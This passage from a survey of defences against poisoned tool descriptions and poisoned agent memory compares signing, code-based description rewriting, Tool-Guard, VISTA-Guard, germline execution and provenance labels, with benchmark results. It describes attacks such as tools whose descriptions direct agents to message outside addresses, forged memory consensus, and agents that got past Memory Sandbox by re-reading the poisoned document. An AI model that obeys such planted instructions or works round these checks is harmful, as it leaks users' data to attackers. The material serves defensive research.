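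Chen and colleagues examined the 38 clean tasks that the combined defences left unfinished. Interactions between the defences caused the failure in 30 of them, while a single defence caused the same failure by itself in only six. In a related test, spotlighting added its markers to a file's ID number, so the file tool couldn't find the file. Each defence may work as intended and still damage something that another defence or a tool needs.

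When the team preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, the agent recovered to completing 35% of clean tasks, and still no attack succeeded. The collapse was partly specific to Gemini. With the original combination, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of clean tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 50.0%.

The share of users' tasks an agent completes under attack helps distinguish a secure agent from a broken one. On Gemini, this share was 63.8% without a defence, 75.0% with delimiters and the tool filter, and 7.1% with the four defences.

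## Checking tool descriptions against code and limiting their influence

A detector that reads only a tool description can't tell whether a plausible claim in it is true. Some defences therefore use evidence from outside the description, such as the version the user approved, the tool's code or its behaviour so far. Because some poisoned descriptions will still reach the agent, Tool-Guard instead limits which other tools they can affect.

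### Signing and fingerprinting an approved description

MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. An attacker can carry out a rug pull without the publisher's involvement by breaking into an approved server and changing its tool descriptions.

Fingerprinting, which Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend, detects such changes by comparing the hash of the current description, $H(d_t)$, with the stored hash of the approved one, $H(d_0)$. If the hashes differ, the text has changed, even if only by a comma, and the software can withhold the tool until the user approves it again. Hashing takes almost no time.

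A signature adds evidence of who published a tool's definition. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered definition.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) combines the two methods in a proposed extension to MCP. The signed definition contains the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, version number and required permissions. The software rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it looks up the last approved version. The user has to approve every new tool, every new version, and any definition whose hash has changed while its version number has not. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends checking signatures both when the software loads a tool and when the agent calls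 it.

Older versions are a problem because their signatures remain valid. *MCP-38* warns that an attacker could force the software back to a version with a known flaw. ETDI's sample code lets developers choose whether to allow, warn about or block older versions.

For practical purposes, a hash comparison never misses a change and never reports one that didn't happen. But most changes are presumably legitimate updates, and a user who gets many approval requests may stop reading them.

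Neither method detects a description that was malicious from the start. If a user approves one of ToolHijacker's tools, the hash will match until the attacker changes the text. The attacker can also sign the tool with their own valid key, since a signature only prevents them from posing as another publisher.

Both methods also protect the definition rather than the tool's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool that begins searching the user's documents after approval, while its name and version number stay the same. They suggest adding a hash of the tool's interface specification to the definition. But a server could start copying documents without changing its interface, so the hash might not catch the change in their example.

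### Writing a new description from the code

A tool's approved description may be false, but its code can show what the tool does. TRUSTDESC, which Ye and colleagues published in April 2026, discards the publisher's description and generates a new one from the code. Dolcetti and colleagues' description rewriting uses the same idea, but TRUSTDESC also removes misleading text from the code and tests the new description.

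TRUSTDESC starts with the tool's name and the server's source code. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then traces the other functions it can reach. A language model removes branches that can never run for this tool. On one server, for example, a shared search function can filter papers by year, but the arXiv search tool never passes it a year. If the code for the year filter stayed in, a model might describe a feature the tool doesn't have.

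Next, a model writes a summary, a list of functions and a specification of the inputs. An attacker could put persuasive text in the code, so TRUSTDESC deletes all comments and documentation before this step. It also cuts function and variable names to 20 characters and removes promotional words such as "best" from them.

Finally, TRUSTDESC tests the draft. A model turns each testable claim into a small task, an agent attempts the task, and an LLM judge reads the log. According to one draft, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so TRUSTDESC replaced the claim with a statement that formulas must begin with one.

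The agent sees only the finished description. TRUSTDESC never decides whether the original was malicious, so it has no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

Ye and colleagues tested TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the publishers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with TRUSTDESC's. Half of the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have slightly favoured TRUSTDESC, but at most two tasks worked only with the originals. Many of the originals were also poor, and seven of the 52 didn't explain the tool's inputs. Each new description took 25.7 seconds and cost 1.3 cents to produce with Gemini 3 Flash, and cost 10.6 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most expensive model in the study. A developer pays this once per tool, and the new descriptions hardly changed the cost of running the agent.

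The evidence on attacks is more limited. The team checked the new descriptions of seven published poisoned tools, five explicit and two implicit, by hand and found none of the harmful instructions or biased claims. The design nearly guarantees this result, because TRUSTDESC doesn't use the publisher's description. The team didn't measure attack success on these tools.

TRUSTDESC should weaken attacks that rely on exaggerated claims, because a tool needs better code to get a better description. When agents chose between a tool and a copy with one feature missing, they picked the copy only 18.8% of the time. They picked copies without security checks 41.6% of the time, so the new descriptions reflected missing features much better than missing safeguards.

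An attacker can still try to influence the description through names in the code. Over 15 rounds, a model renamed functions and variables to make agents prefer one of two otherwise identical tools. Agents picked the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, depending on the round. A rate of 50% would mean no influence. The rate showed no upward trend, which the paper treats as evidence of robustness, but an attacker would publish the version from the best round. The 67.4% may be partly luck, since 12 tools with four tasks each give only about 48 choices per round.

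TRUSTDESC needs a tool's source code and assumes that the code does nothing overtly malicious, leaving such cases to malware scanners. The need for source code rules out many tools. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those servers were remote or required a paid account.

### Comparing the description with the code

Song and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, keeps the publisher's description but checks it against the code. A language model first summarises what the tool's code and its helper functions do, without relying on the description. The same model then judges whether the summary and the description match, and gives a reason if they don't. If a currency converter's description includes an instruction to copy the user's contacts to a file, but nothing in the code deals with contacts, the model should report a mismatch. The software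 can then block the tool.

The test used the same 503 descriptions on which PromptArmor and DataSentinel missed most of the poison. The results depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Poisoned descriptions missed | Clean descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Phi-4 | 3.7% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.2% | 15.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.1% | 0.8% |

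Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy, 93.8%. Its other figures are approximate because the paper's error analysis lists 16 missed tools and 15 false alarms, which would be rates of 4.2% and 11.9%.

Providing the code cut Qwen3-8B's false positives from nearly all the clean descriptions to 9.5%, although the model began to miss some poisoned ones. The two tests used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

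Even so, someone who installed 20 honest tools could expect two or three false alarms from Qwen3-14B. In 14 of its 15 false alarms, the description overstated what the code did, for example by describing a detailed analysis that the benchmark's simplified code only simulated. Real tools with complete code might cause fewer of these alarms, but honest descriptions can also exaggerate or refer to other tools in ways the code doesn't support.

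The poison in this test consisted of explicit commands, so the results don't show how well the method detects implicit poison. The method could in principle expose a false claim about a tool's functions. A claim that a tool is the most trusted of its kind would be harder to detect, because it can't be checked against the code.

The method also assumes that the defender can read the code and that the code is harmless. If the code steals data and the description says so, the two match and the tool passes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that misleading comments in the code could deceive the model, but they didn't test this.

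### Tool-Guard: keeping poisoned descriptions away from other tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues designed Tool-Guard in 2026 for cross-tool poisoning, in which one tool's description makes the agent misuse another tool. When Tool-Guard detects a suspicious call, it separates the misused tool from the other tools' descriptions. It doesn't check whether those descriptions are honest, and it doesn't need to identify which one caused the problem.

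The software keeps two lists of tools. The main list starts with every tool on it, and the influenced list starts empty. At each step, the model plans twice, once with each list:

$$a^A \sim \pi(m, D_{\text{influenced}}), \qquad a^B \sim \pi(m, D_{\text{main}}).$$

Here $m$ is the conversation and results so far, $D$ is the set of descriptions on a list, $\pi$ is the model that plans, and $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the two proposed actions. The model can also answer that no tool on the list is suitable. If only one plan contains a tool call, the software uses that plan. If both do, it chooses by a fixed rule or at random.

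A language model then checks the call twice before it runs. In the alignment check, it judges whether the tool suits the user's request and the steps taken so far. In the suspicion check, it judges whether the inputs, such as recipients and account numbers, come from the request or from earlier results. If either check fails, the software moves the tool to the influenced list and plans again. It attempts the same call at most three times.

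Suppose a user asks an agent to put tomorrow's forecast for Oslo in the calendar. The agent has a forecast tool, a calendar tool, a messaging tool and a unit converter. The converter's description includes the false claim that every forecast must first be sent to an outside address. The model reads all four descriptions and proposes sending a message there. The software blocks this call, which fails the alignment check because the user didn't ask for a message, and the suspicion check because the address appears in neither the request nor any tool result.

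It then moves the messaging tool to the influenced list, although the poison is in the converter's description. When the model plans with the messaging tool alone, it finds no suitable tool. When the model plans with the other three, it still reads the false rule but cannot send a message, so it picks the forecast tool. Both checks pass, and the agent then fills in the calendar. If the user had also wanted to message a colleague, the agent could still have used the messaging tool from the influenced list, without the model reading the converter's description alongside it.

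The table gives results on the AgentDojo tasks that the team also used to test five earlier defences.

| Model | Attack success, without → with | Clean tasks completed, without → with | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.30% → 2.06% | 76.29% → 72.16% | 54.64% → 58.76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.31% → 1.03% | 64.95% → 68.04% | 59.79% → 58.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.96% → 1.03% | 69.07% → 78.35% | 57.73% → 50.52% |
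| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.58% → 0.00% | 60.82% → 62.89% | 27.84% → 37.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.12% → 1.03% | 69.07% → 69.07% | 72.16% → 67.01% |

On GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 42 to two, so 5% remained, compared with 24% for the tool filter, the best of those five. Tool-Guard may impair ordinary work on GPT-4o more than the table shows. Over five repeated runs with Tool-Guard, the agent completed an average of 69.08% of clean tasks, while the paper's six undefended runs average about 77%.

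In tests on GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used 45% more tokens than an undefended agent on clean tasks and 39% more under attack, which the paper rounds to about 50%. The delay is a bigger drawback, because tasks took about 3.7 times as long. An average clean banking task took 15 seconds instead of four.

Most of the security comes from the two checks. Used alone on GPT-4o, they kept attack success at 2.06%, but the agent finished far fewer tasks. Shi, Wang and colleagues also tried hiding suspect tools completely instead of moving them to a separate list. This gave an attack success rate of 3.09%, and the agent completed 62.89% of clean tasks, compared with 72.16% for the full system. The separate lists therefore mainly help the agent keep working after a blocked call.

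It isn't clear how separate the two lists were in these tests. The method section describes two planning requests with one list in each, but the prompt in the appendix puts both lists in a single request and tells the model to choose from only one. With that prompt, the converter's description would still be in the model's context when it considered the messaging tool, so the separation would depend on the model following an instruction. The measured results would be the same, but isolation might not explain them.

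Shi, Wang and colleagues also argue that attackers are unlikely to influence the checks, because the checks exclude poisoned descriptions. However, the alignment prompt includes the description of whichever tool the agent wants to call. In the Oslo example, that is the messaging tool's description, which is not poisoned. If it were, the checking model would read the attacker's text. Even so, attack success stayed in the low single digits in the team's stress test with poisoned critical tools.

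Tool descriptions adapted to get past the checks succeeded at most 2.06% of the time. That test used GPT-4o-mini, which resisted most of these attacks even without a defence. Using GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash would have made the test harder.

The paper suggests that attackers must choose between explicit poison, which is easier to detect, and subtle poison, which is less effective. ToolHijacker's results don't fit this well, since its descriptions were both subtle and highly effective. Calls to its tools would probably pass both the suspicion check and the alignment check, because all their inputs can come from the user's request.

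### Tools that behave well until a hidden condition is met

A tool's code can also be dangerous, even if its description looks fine. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that seem to work normally while an agent tries them out, then do harm when a later call meets a hidden condition.

The TRUST-Bench benchmark (May 2026) contains 1,970 episodes. In each one, the agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call, which the defence must allow or reject. The benchmark pairs malicious cases with harmless ones that have the same interface. In one example, a search tool becomes harmful only if the agent exports the results with certain safety settings switched off.

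Two existing guards, ToolShield and GuardAgent, allowed every malicious call, and so did a simple LLM judge. A judge running on GPT-5.4 allowed only 22.2% of them, but it also rejected 80.4% of the harmless calls.

VISTA-Guard, the team's own defence, combines evidence from the trial calls with the details of the final one. It counts warnings, failed consistency checks and cases where the tool returned a different item from the one requested. A fine-tuned language model reads these counts and the final call's settings, then scores the labels "low risk" and "high risk". If $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the log-probabilities of the two labels, the risk score is

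$$r = \frac{e^{s_{\text{high}}}}{e^{s_{\text{low}}} + e^{s_{\text{high}}}},$$

and the software rejects the call if $r$ reaches a threshold set on the training data.

The best version of VISTA-Guard, built on Mistral-7B, allowed 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. Versions using five other models allowed 4.6% to 9.6% of malicious calls and rejected 10.6% to 40.4% of harmless ones. In a test on unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard allowed 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones, which would be a serious nuisance in everyday use.

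VISTA-Guard depends on the malicious tool leaving some trace during the trials. In one of the paper's examples, both consistency checks found altered data before the agent proposed the final call. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B rejected 89.0% of harmless calls when Yan and colleagues removed the trial evidence. A tool that behaved correctly until its condition was met would probably cause a similar problem. One of the counts records whether the tool appeared to be triggered, and it isn't obvious how an agent could observe that in a real tool.

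Yan and colleagues didn't test signing, TRUSTDESC, the comparison of descriptions with code, or Tool-Guard, but the designs suggest how each would perform. A signature would stay valid because the tool doesn't change. A model reading the code might notice the hidden condition, but both code-based methods assume the code is harmless. Tool-Guard might block a final call with unusual inputs, but it has no basis for blocking a call that the user wants and the tool then abuses.

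### Limiting what a malicious tool can leak

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) restrict what a malicious tool can disclose without trying to detect the tool. To show why signatures aren't enough, they built a signed tool that sends documents to an outside text-recognition service. Its hidden code kept confidential items from earlier calls, such as a salary sheet, and added them to a later request about an invoice. The signature was valid and the service was approved. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and internet addresses a tool can reach, did not stop the leak in any trial.

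The team's own method, germline execution, runs each call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service receives the invoice but never the salary sheet, so it can't leak the sheet. The team detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the other set-ups leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

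Germline execution requires a company to first label its data and decide which services may see what. It controls only where data goes, so a poisoned description could still make the agent give a harmful command to a permitted service, such as an order to pay the wrong person.

### What each defence can guarantee

Some of these defences enforce a definite rule, while others offer only a success rate measured on particular tests.

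| Defence | What it needs | What it ensures or achieved | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored hash | The approved description | Detects any later change to the text | Text that was malicious when approved |
| Signature | The publisher's public key | Confirms whose key signed the definition | A dishonest publisher |
| TRUSTDESC | Source code | Replaces the publisher's description | Misleading names and malicious code |
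| Comparison with code | Source code | Missed 3.5% of explicit poison with the best model | Malicious code that matches its description |
| Tool-Guard | The request and earlier results | Cut attack success to about 2% or less on five models | Malicious tools that suit the task |
| VISTA-Guard | Evidence from trial calls | Allowed 4.2% of malicious calls in its best version | Tools that leave no trace during trials |
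| Germline execution | Labelled data | Sends each service only data it may see, if the copies stay isolated | Harmful commands to permitted services |

Simple checks can make more demanding ones more practical. For example, software can store a hash of a tool's description and repeat the comparison with the code when the description no longer matches the hash. Song and colleagues propose this kind of automatic recheck as future work.

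Checking a tool's description against its code wouldn't help much with a remote server whose code the user can't inspect, because the publisher can change what the tool does without editing its description. Tool-Guard works without the code, so it can still check the agent's calls to such a server, but it can't control what the server does with the data it receives.

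## Checking memories at the time of use and limiting what they can trigger

A check that runs when the agent retrieves a memory can use the user's request and the other entries from the same search, which a write-time filter doesn't have. If the check runs after the agent has made a plan, it can also examine the proposed action. In the example of the finance team's second mailbox, it could examine both notes together with the draft email to the outsider.

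A check at the time of use can score the risk of a retrieved memory given the request, the other retrieved entries and the proposed action. This should help most against *MemPoison*'s split attacks, which do harm only alongside other entries, and its dormant attacks, which do harm only in a particular situation. But by then the agent may have lost the record of where the memory came from.

### How poison moves through five memory systems

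*MemoryDojo* (Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tracks a single piece of poison through an agent's later work. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that share one memory. In 93, all the tasks come from one area, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mix four areas, and the last 31 add a long history of honest conversations before the mixed tasks.

After the session in which the poison arrives, an LLM judge searches the memory for exact copies, reworded versions and fragments of the poison. It repeats the search on whatever the agent retrieves in each later session. The benchmark compares the memory before and after the first write to separate original entries from later copies.

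The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 single-area trajectories, with poison not tuned to the memory system. "Copy" means a poisoned entry that the agent wrote or rewrote after the first session.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that included a copy | Later tasks that followed it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
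| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 39.72% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 37.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 22.72% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 18.15% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 21.89% | 7.90% | 14.52% |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, so most of the difference between them came after storage. A-MEM searches whole notes about past sessions, which makes it likely to find the poison. Graphiti also stores the full session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these can omit the attacker's text. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts before storing anything, which probably discarded some of the poison.

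Agents usually didn't follow the poisoned memory entries they retrieved. On four systems, they followed the poison in about 23% of the tasks where they retrieved it, and on Mem0 in 14%. A check at retrieval therefore has many chances to catch an entry before it does harm. But deleting only the original entry may come too late, since up to 40% of poisoned retrievals included a copy of it.

Adding about 50 sessions of benign history to memory reduced retrieval of the poison and the resulting harm on every system, compared with similar runs without that history. The agent using Letta never followed the poison. The agent using Memora followed it in 5.32% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.16% of runs. These runs mixed different kinds of work and apparently used stronger poison, so they aren't comparable with the table. Yang and colleagues didn't test any defences.

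### Cross-checking a memory against related ones

In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether retrieved memories lead to the same action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent retrieves four records of earlier payments. Three lead to the account on file. The fourth is poisoned and may look normal on its own, but it leads to a different account.

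For each retrieved memory $m_i$, the model explains how it would use that memory to answer the request. It then reduces the explanation to a path $\rho_i$, a chain of things and the relations between them. A scoring function $S$ measures how far each path departs from the whole set of paths $P$, and the agent keeps only the memories

$$\{\,m_i : S(\rho_i, P) \le \tau\,\},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The software saves each rejected path in a second memory as a lesson. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a similar one. This is meant to stop an agent from saving a bad result and later using it as a precedent.

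Wei and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both from 2024, with two search methods, DPR and REALM. One agent answered questions about health records, and the other answered general-knowledge questions. The table gives attack success without and with the defence.

| Model and search method | Health records, at retrieval | Health records, end to end | General knowledge, end to end |
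|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.13% | 100% → 36.17% | 36.00% → 23.25% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.12% | 100% → 36.17% | 48.14% → 42.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.13% | 100% → 12.77% | 28.18% → 17.99% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0.00% | 100% → 6.38% | 53.84% → 34.37% |

*A-MemGuard* (ICML 2026) claims a reduction of over 95% in its abstract. That figure matches the result for the retrieval stage of the health-records test. The largest end-to-end reduction was 94%, and the reductions on general knowledge were between 11% and 36%. The health-records percentages appear to be fractions of 47, so one case accounts for about two percentage points.

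The end-to-end figures may make the defence look worse than it is. With Llama and DPR on general knowledge, no attack succeeded at retrieval or in the agent's reasoning once the defence was on, but 42.85% were still counted as successful end to end. Many of these were probably wrong answers the agent would have given without an attack.

A second test used an attack that enters memory through normal-looking questions. The defence cut attack success from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% on Llama. An LLM judge that examined entries one at a time left attack success at 56.7% and 60.0%, respectively. This is fairly good evidence that comparing memories reveals something that checking them one at a time misses. Accuracy on clean tasks rose in four of eight set-ups and fell in the other four, by up to 11.7 points.

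The check worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. In one health-records set-up, end-to-end attack success was 42.13% with two memories and 4.25% with eight. However, *MemPoison* found that split attacks on undefended agents succeeded more often when more memories were retrieved, so a developer who raises the limit is relying on the extra memories not being poisoned.

### When the related memories are also poisoned

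Wei and colleagues assume that only a small share of the memory is malicious, but the vote depends on the share among the few entries that the agent retrieves. Four poisoned entries in a memory of 10,000 could fill all four places if they are about the same supplier. If they filled three, the software would discard the honest entry as the outlier and save that entry's reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

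*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few entries but fails against FARMA, which adds consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. The copies in *MemoryDojo* suggest that an agent could also build such a consensus itself from one successful write.

The check has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves only one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that adapted A-MemGuard to its own agents, skips the check in that case. *When Agents Remember Too Much* says the method doesn't apply to factual memories at all, because they contain no reasoning to compare. That seems a little strong, since A-MemGuard has the model write the reasoning at the time of the request. But a fact such as a colleague's new email address may well be the only record on its subject, which would leave the check with nothing to compare it to.

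Deshmukh and Das suggest in *MemShield* that a defence check the metadata of a batch of retrieved entries as well as their content, because coordinated entries tend to leave a pattern in the metadata. This check might detect a false consensus that A-MemGuard would accept.

### Six defences at four layers

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences at four layers of an agent. Leong published the paper in May and replaced several results in an October revision after finding a bug in a memory tool. The main test used nine open-weight models, chosen because the attack had succeeded against all of them in a trial.

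In the first session, the agent finds a document disguised as a company rule about copying outgoing email to an auditor, and saves the rule. Two harmless sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to draft a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends anything to the attacker.

| Defence | Layer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% |
| Relevance filter on the request | Input | 88.9% |
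| Injection classifier on the request | Input | 88.9% |
| Injection classifier on retrieved documents | Retrieval | 88.9% |
| Small LLM judge on retrieved documents | Retrieval | 88.9% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Instructions | 77.8% |
| Memory Sandbox | Tools | 11.1% |

Each model ran 40 times with each defence, but almost every model gave the same result all 40 times. The test therefore provides closer to nine observations per defence than 360, and six of the nine models belong to the Qwen family. The improvement from the security rules came from a single model, whose undefended result Leong later couldn't reproduce.

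The input filters could not catch the poison because it came from a document and they examined only the user's request. The retrieval filters did examine the document, but their detectors were weak. One was a classifier built from 60 examples, and the other was a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. When Leong gave the document to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials and flagged none of ten benign compliance documents. The test repeated a single poisoned document outside a working agent, but it suggests that the small judges failed because they were not capable enough, not because of where they were placed.

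Memory Sandbox removes the tool that reads stored facts, so the agent can list the names of its memories but not see their contents. This stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. On the ninth, QwQ-32B, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 100%, though that result didn't reproduce.

The way around the sandbox did reproduce. Some models that couldn't read the stored rule went back to the document library and found the original. On Amazon's Bedrock service, this let the attack succeed in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. GPT-5.1 did the same in 74 of 99 runs, but in none of 285 when Leong also removed document search. (The GPT-5.1 runs predate the bug fix, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.)

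Leong's figures show almost no loss of function, because every model still attempted the email when nobody was attacking. But that task didn't require any memories, and Leong didn't measure tasks that do. The loss on those tasks would presumably be severe, since the agent couldn't read the facts it had stored. Under attack, one model stopped working on the email once it couldn't read the stored rule.

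Leong also tried a milder limit that keeps the recall tool but strips forwarding rules and any email address that the user hasn't mentioned in the current message. On three models, attack success fell from 100% to 0%. Leong calls this a proof of concept that an attacker could evade by disguising the address. The limit would also strip a colleague's genuine address, which is one of the more useful things an agent can remember.

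A stored rule can fail to trigger for reasons unrelated to safety. In the draft-only task, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no email to anyone. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, the attack succeeded in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

### Screening both when storing and when retrieving

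The strict two-judge filter in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) is one part of a defence called AM-Sentry. The other part checks each memory again when the agent retrieves it. An LLM judge drops any entry that is irrelevant to the request, contains directives, contradicts trusted information, or makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. The judge may keep a directive from a trusted source, so a user's own standing instructions can survive.

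The attacks came in 16 scenarios, by email and calendar invitation. The paper tested five memory systems with four models: GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Llama 3.1 8B. Without a defence, the agents stored the poison about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. PromptArmor detected 85% of the attack messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

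AM-Sentry has three storage policies. The loosest asks a judge only whether a memory would be useful. The middle one computes

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o),$$

where $u$ is the memory's usefulness, $r$ its reliability, $t$ the risk attached to its type and $o$ how clearly the judge can identify its origin. The agent stores the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

The weights explain much of this policy's weakness. Contact details have a type risk of only 0.1, so $V$ cannot exceed 0.1 for a false email address. If the judge considers the address essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 even when the address's reliability is zero, so the agent stores it. On GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least 70% of the poison got past this policy.

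The strictest policy let in an average of 15% of poisoned entries on the three newer models but 77% on Llama. Combined with the retrieval screen, it kept the average success rate of complete attacks below 12% on the newer models and at 20% on Llama. The storage and attack figures aren't directly comparable, because a stored entry doesn't always affect the agent. Even so, the screen seems to have made up for much of Llama's failure to reject poisoned entries at the storage stage. It also brought the attack success rates of the two looser policies to about the same level.

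The defence reduced performance only slightly on questions and tasks about a simulated working week. For A-MEM, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, and the share of correct tool calls mostly held steady. Llama lost more because it blocked legitimate memories. The attackers in this study didn't know about the defence, and according to the paper, the weights were chosen by intuition.

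### Recording where a memory came from

The retrieval screen relies on information about whether an entry came from the user or from a stranger's email, but the entry's wording may not reveal this. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" could be the user's own statement or a line from a web page.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether agents keep that distinction when they turn a conversation into memories. They built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a tool. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real systems, with seven models released in 2026.

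In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories lost the limits their source should have placed on them. In the remaining one, the agent didn't store any of the unauthorised claims. On average, the agents left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% as if they had the user's authority, and stored 8.2% with the source intact. When Zhan and colleagues made the agents keep the claims, 55.8% lost their source. Explicit instructions to preserve the source reduced this to 9.9%.

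Naming a memory's source in its text helped only slightly. Agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time when the memory contained just the claim and 40.5% when it also named the source. Adding a separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced the rate to 5.8%, or 2.7% if the text also named the source, and the agents completed slightly more of their legitimate tasks.

A vague warning cannot replace such a label. When Leong marked recalled memories as unvalidated, both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 still followed the attacker's rule in all 50 runs. In Zhan and colleagues' test, a general warning that memories might be unreliable reduced unauthorised and legitimate actions equally, to about 26% each.

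The labels can be assigned automatically. Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max pick the message that each memory came from, and software then labelled the memory by whether the user, the assistant or a tool had produced that message. The labels matched the reference for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. In the full pipeline, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the number of legitimate tasks completed went from 139 to 140.

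This is the best evidence so far that labels can survive summarising, but it covers only one round of memory writing. The final test used only 70 of the 350 cases, in which unauthorised actions fell from ten to none. Nobody tried to mislead the model that assigned the labels. The action model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, follows labels well, but in the separate test with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when the text didn't name the source.

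### Keeping the label through repeated summaries

Agents summarise more than once, and a label can disappear at any step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, reports that provenance is usually the first thing lost in consolidation, because one unsourced summary replaces many sourced records. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studied the summaries that coding agents make when a session grows too long, and traced the loss of provenance to harmful actions in released agents. Every long session needs such summaries, so agents without a memory feature have the same problem.

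Ordinary programming errors can have this effect too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system whose merging step rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now run an automated test that checks whether merging preserves these fields.

Preserving a label is harder when a summary combines trusted and untrusted text. The cautious rule is to give the summary the label of its least trusted source. Zhan and colleagues tried this by giving every memory the most restrictive label in its conversation. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but legitimate ones also fell, because nearly every conversation included some tool output. A usable label has to reflect the source of the particular claim.

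*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to track this by giving each entry a digital signature and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it, with an estimated weight for each. A signature alone isn't enough, because the agent itself writes and signs the summary. If every link from an outside source to the new entry has a weight above a threshold, the new entry counts as untrusted. The agent can still read it, but the software blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that depend on it.

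The threshold limits how many summaries the label can survive. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight of the $K$th link is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1},$$

which gives 0.31 for the fourth summary and 0.22 for the fifth. With a threshold of 0.30, the fifth summary would lose the untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou set the threshold at 0.10 or below for chains of that length. A lower threshold presumably also marks more honest memories as untrusted, because an outside source needs only a slight influence on them.

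MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack in its main test, while signatures alone stopped one. That test used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so it shows that the rules work when the weights are right. Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with a live model on AgentDojo, using a set-up they deliberately made vulnerable. There, MemLineage cut successful attacks from six of six banking cases to none. In the normal set-up, only one of the six attacks worked without a defence. How accurately a model can estimate the weights over many real sessions remains largely untested.

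*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) includes a simpler policy that doesn't need weights. The software labels each entry when the agent stores it, and blocks every tool that sends data in any session tainted by untrusted content. This works even if the model ignores the label, as does germline execution, which controls where a tool's data can go. But if an agent had recalled a meeting time from a client's email, the policy would also stop it from replying to confirm.
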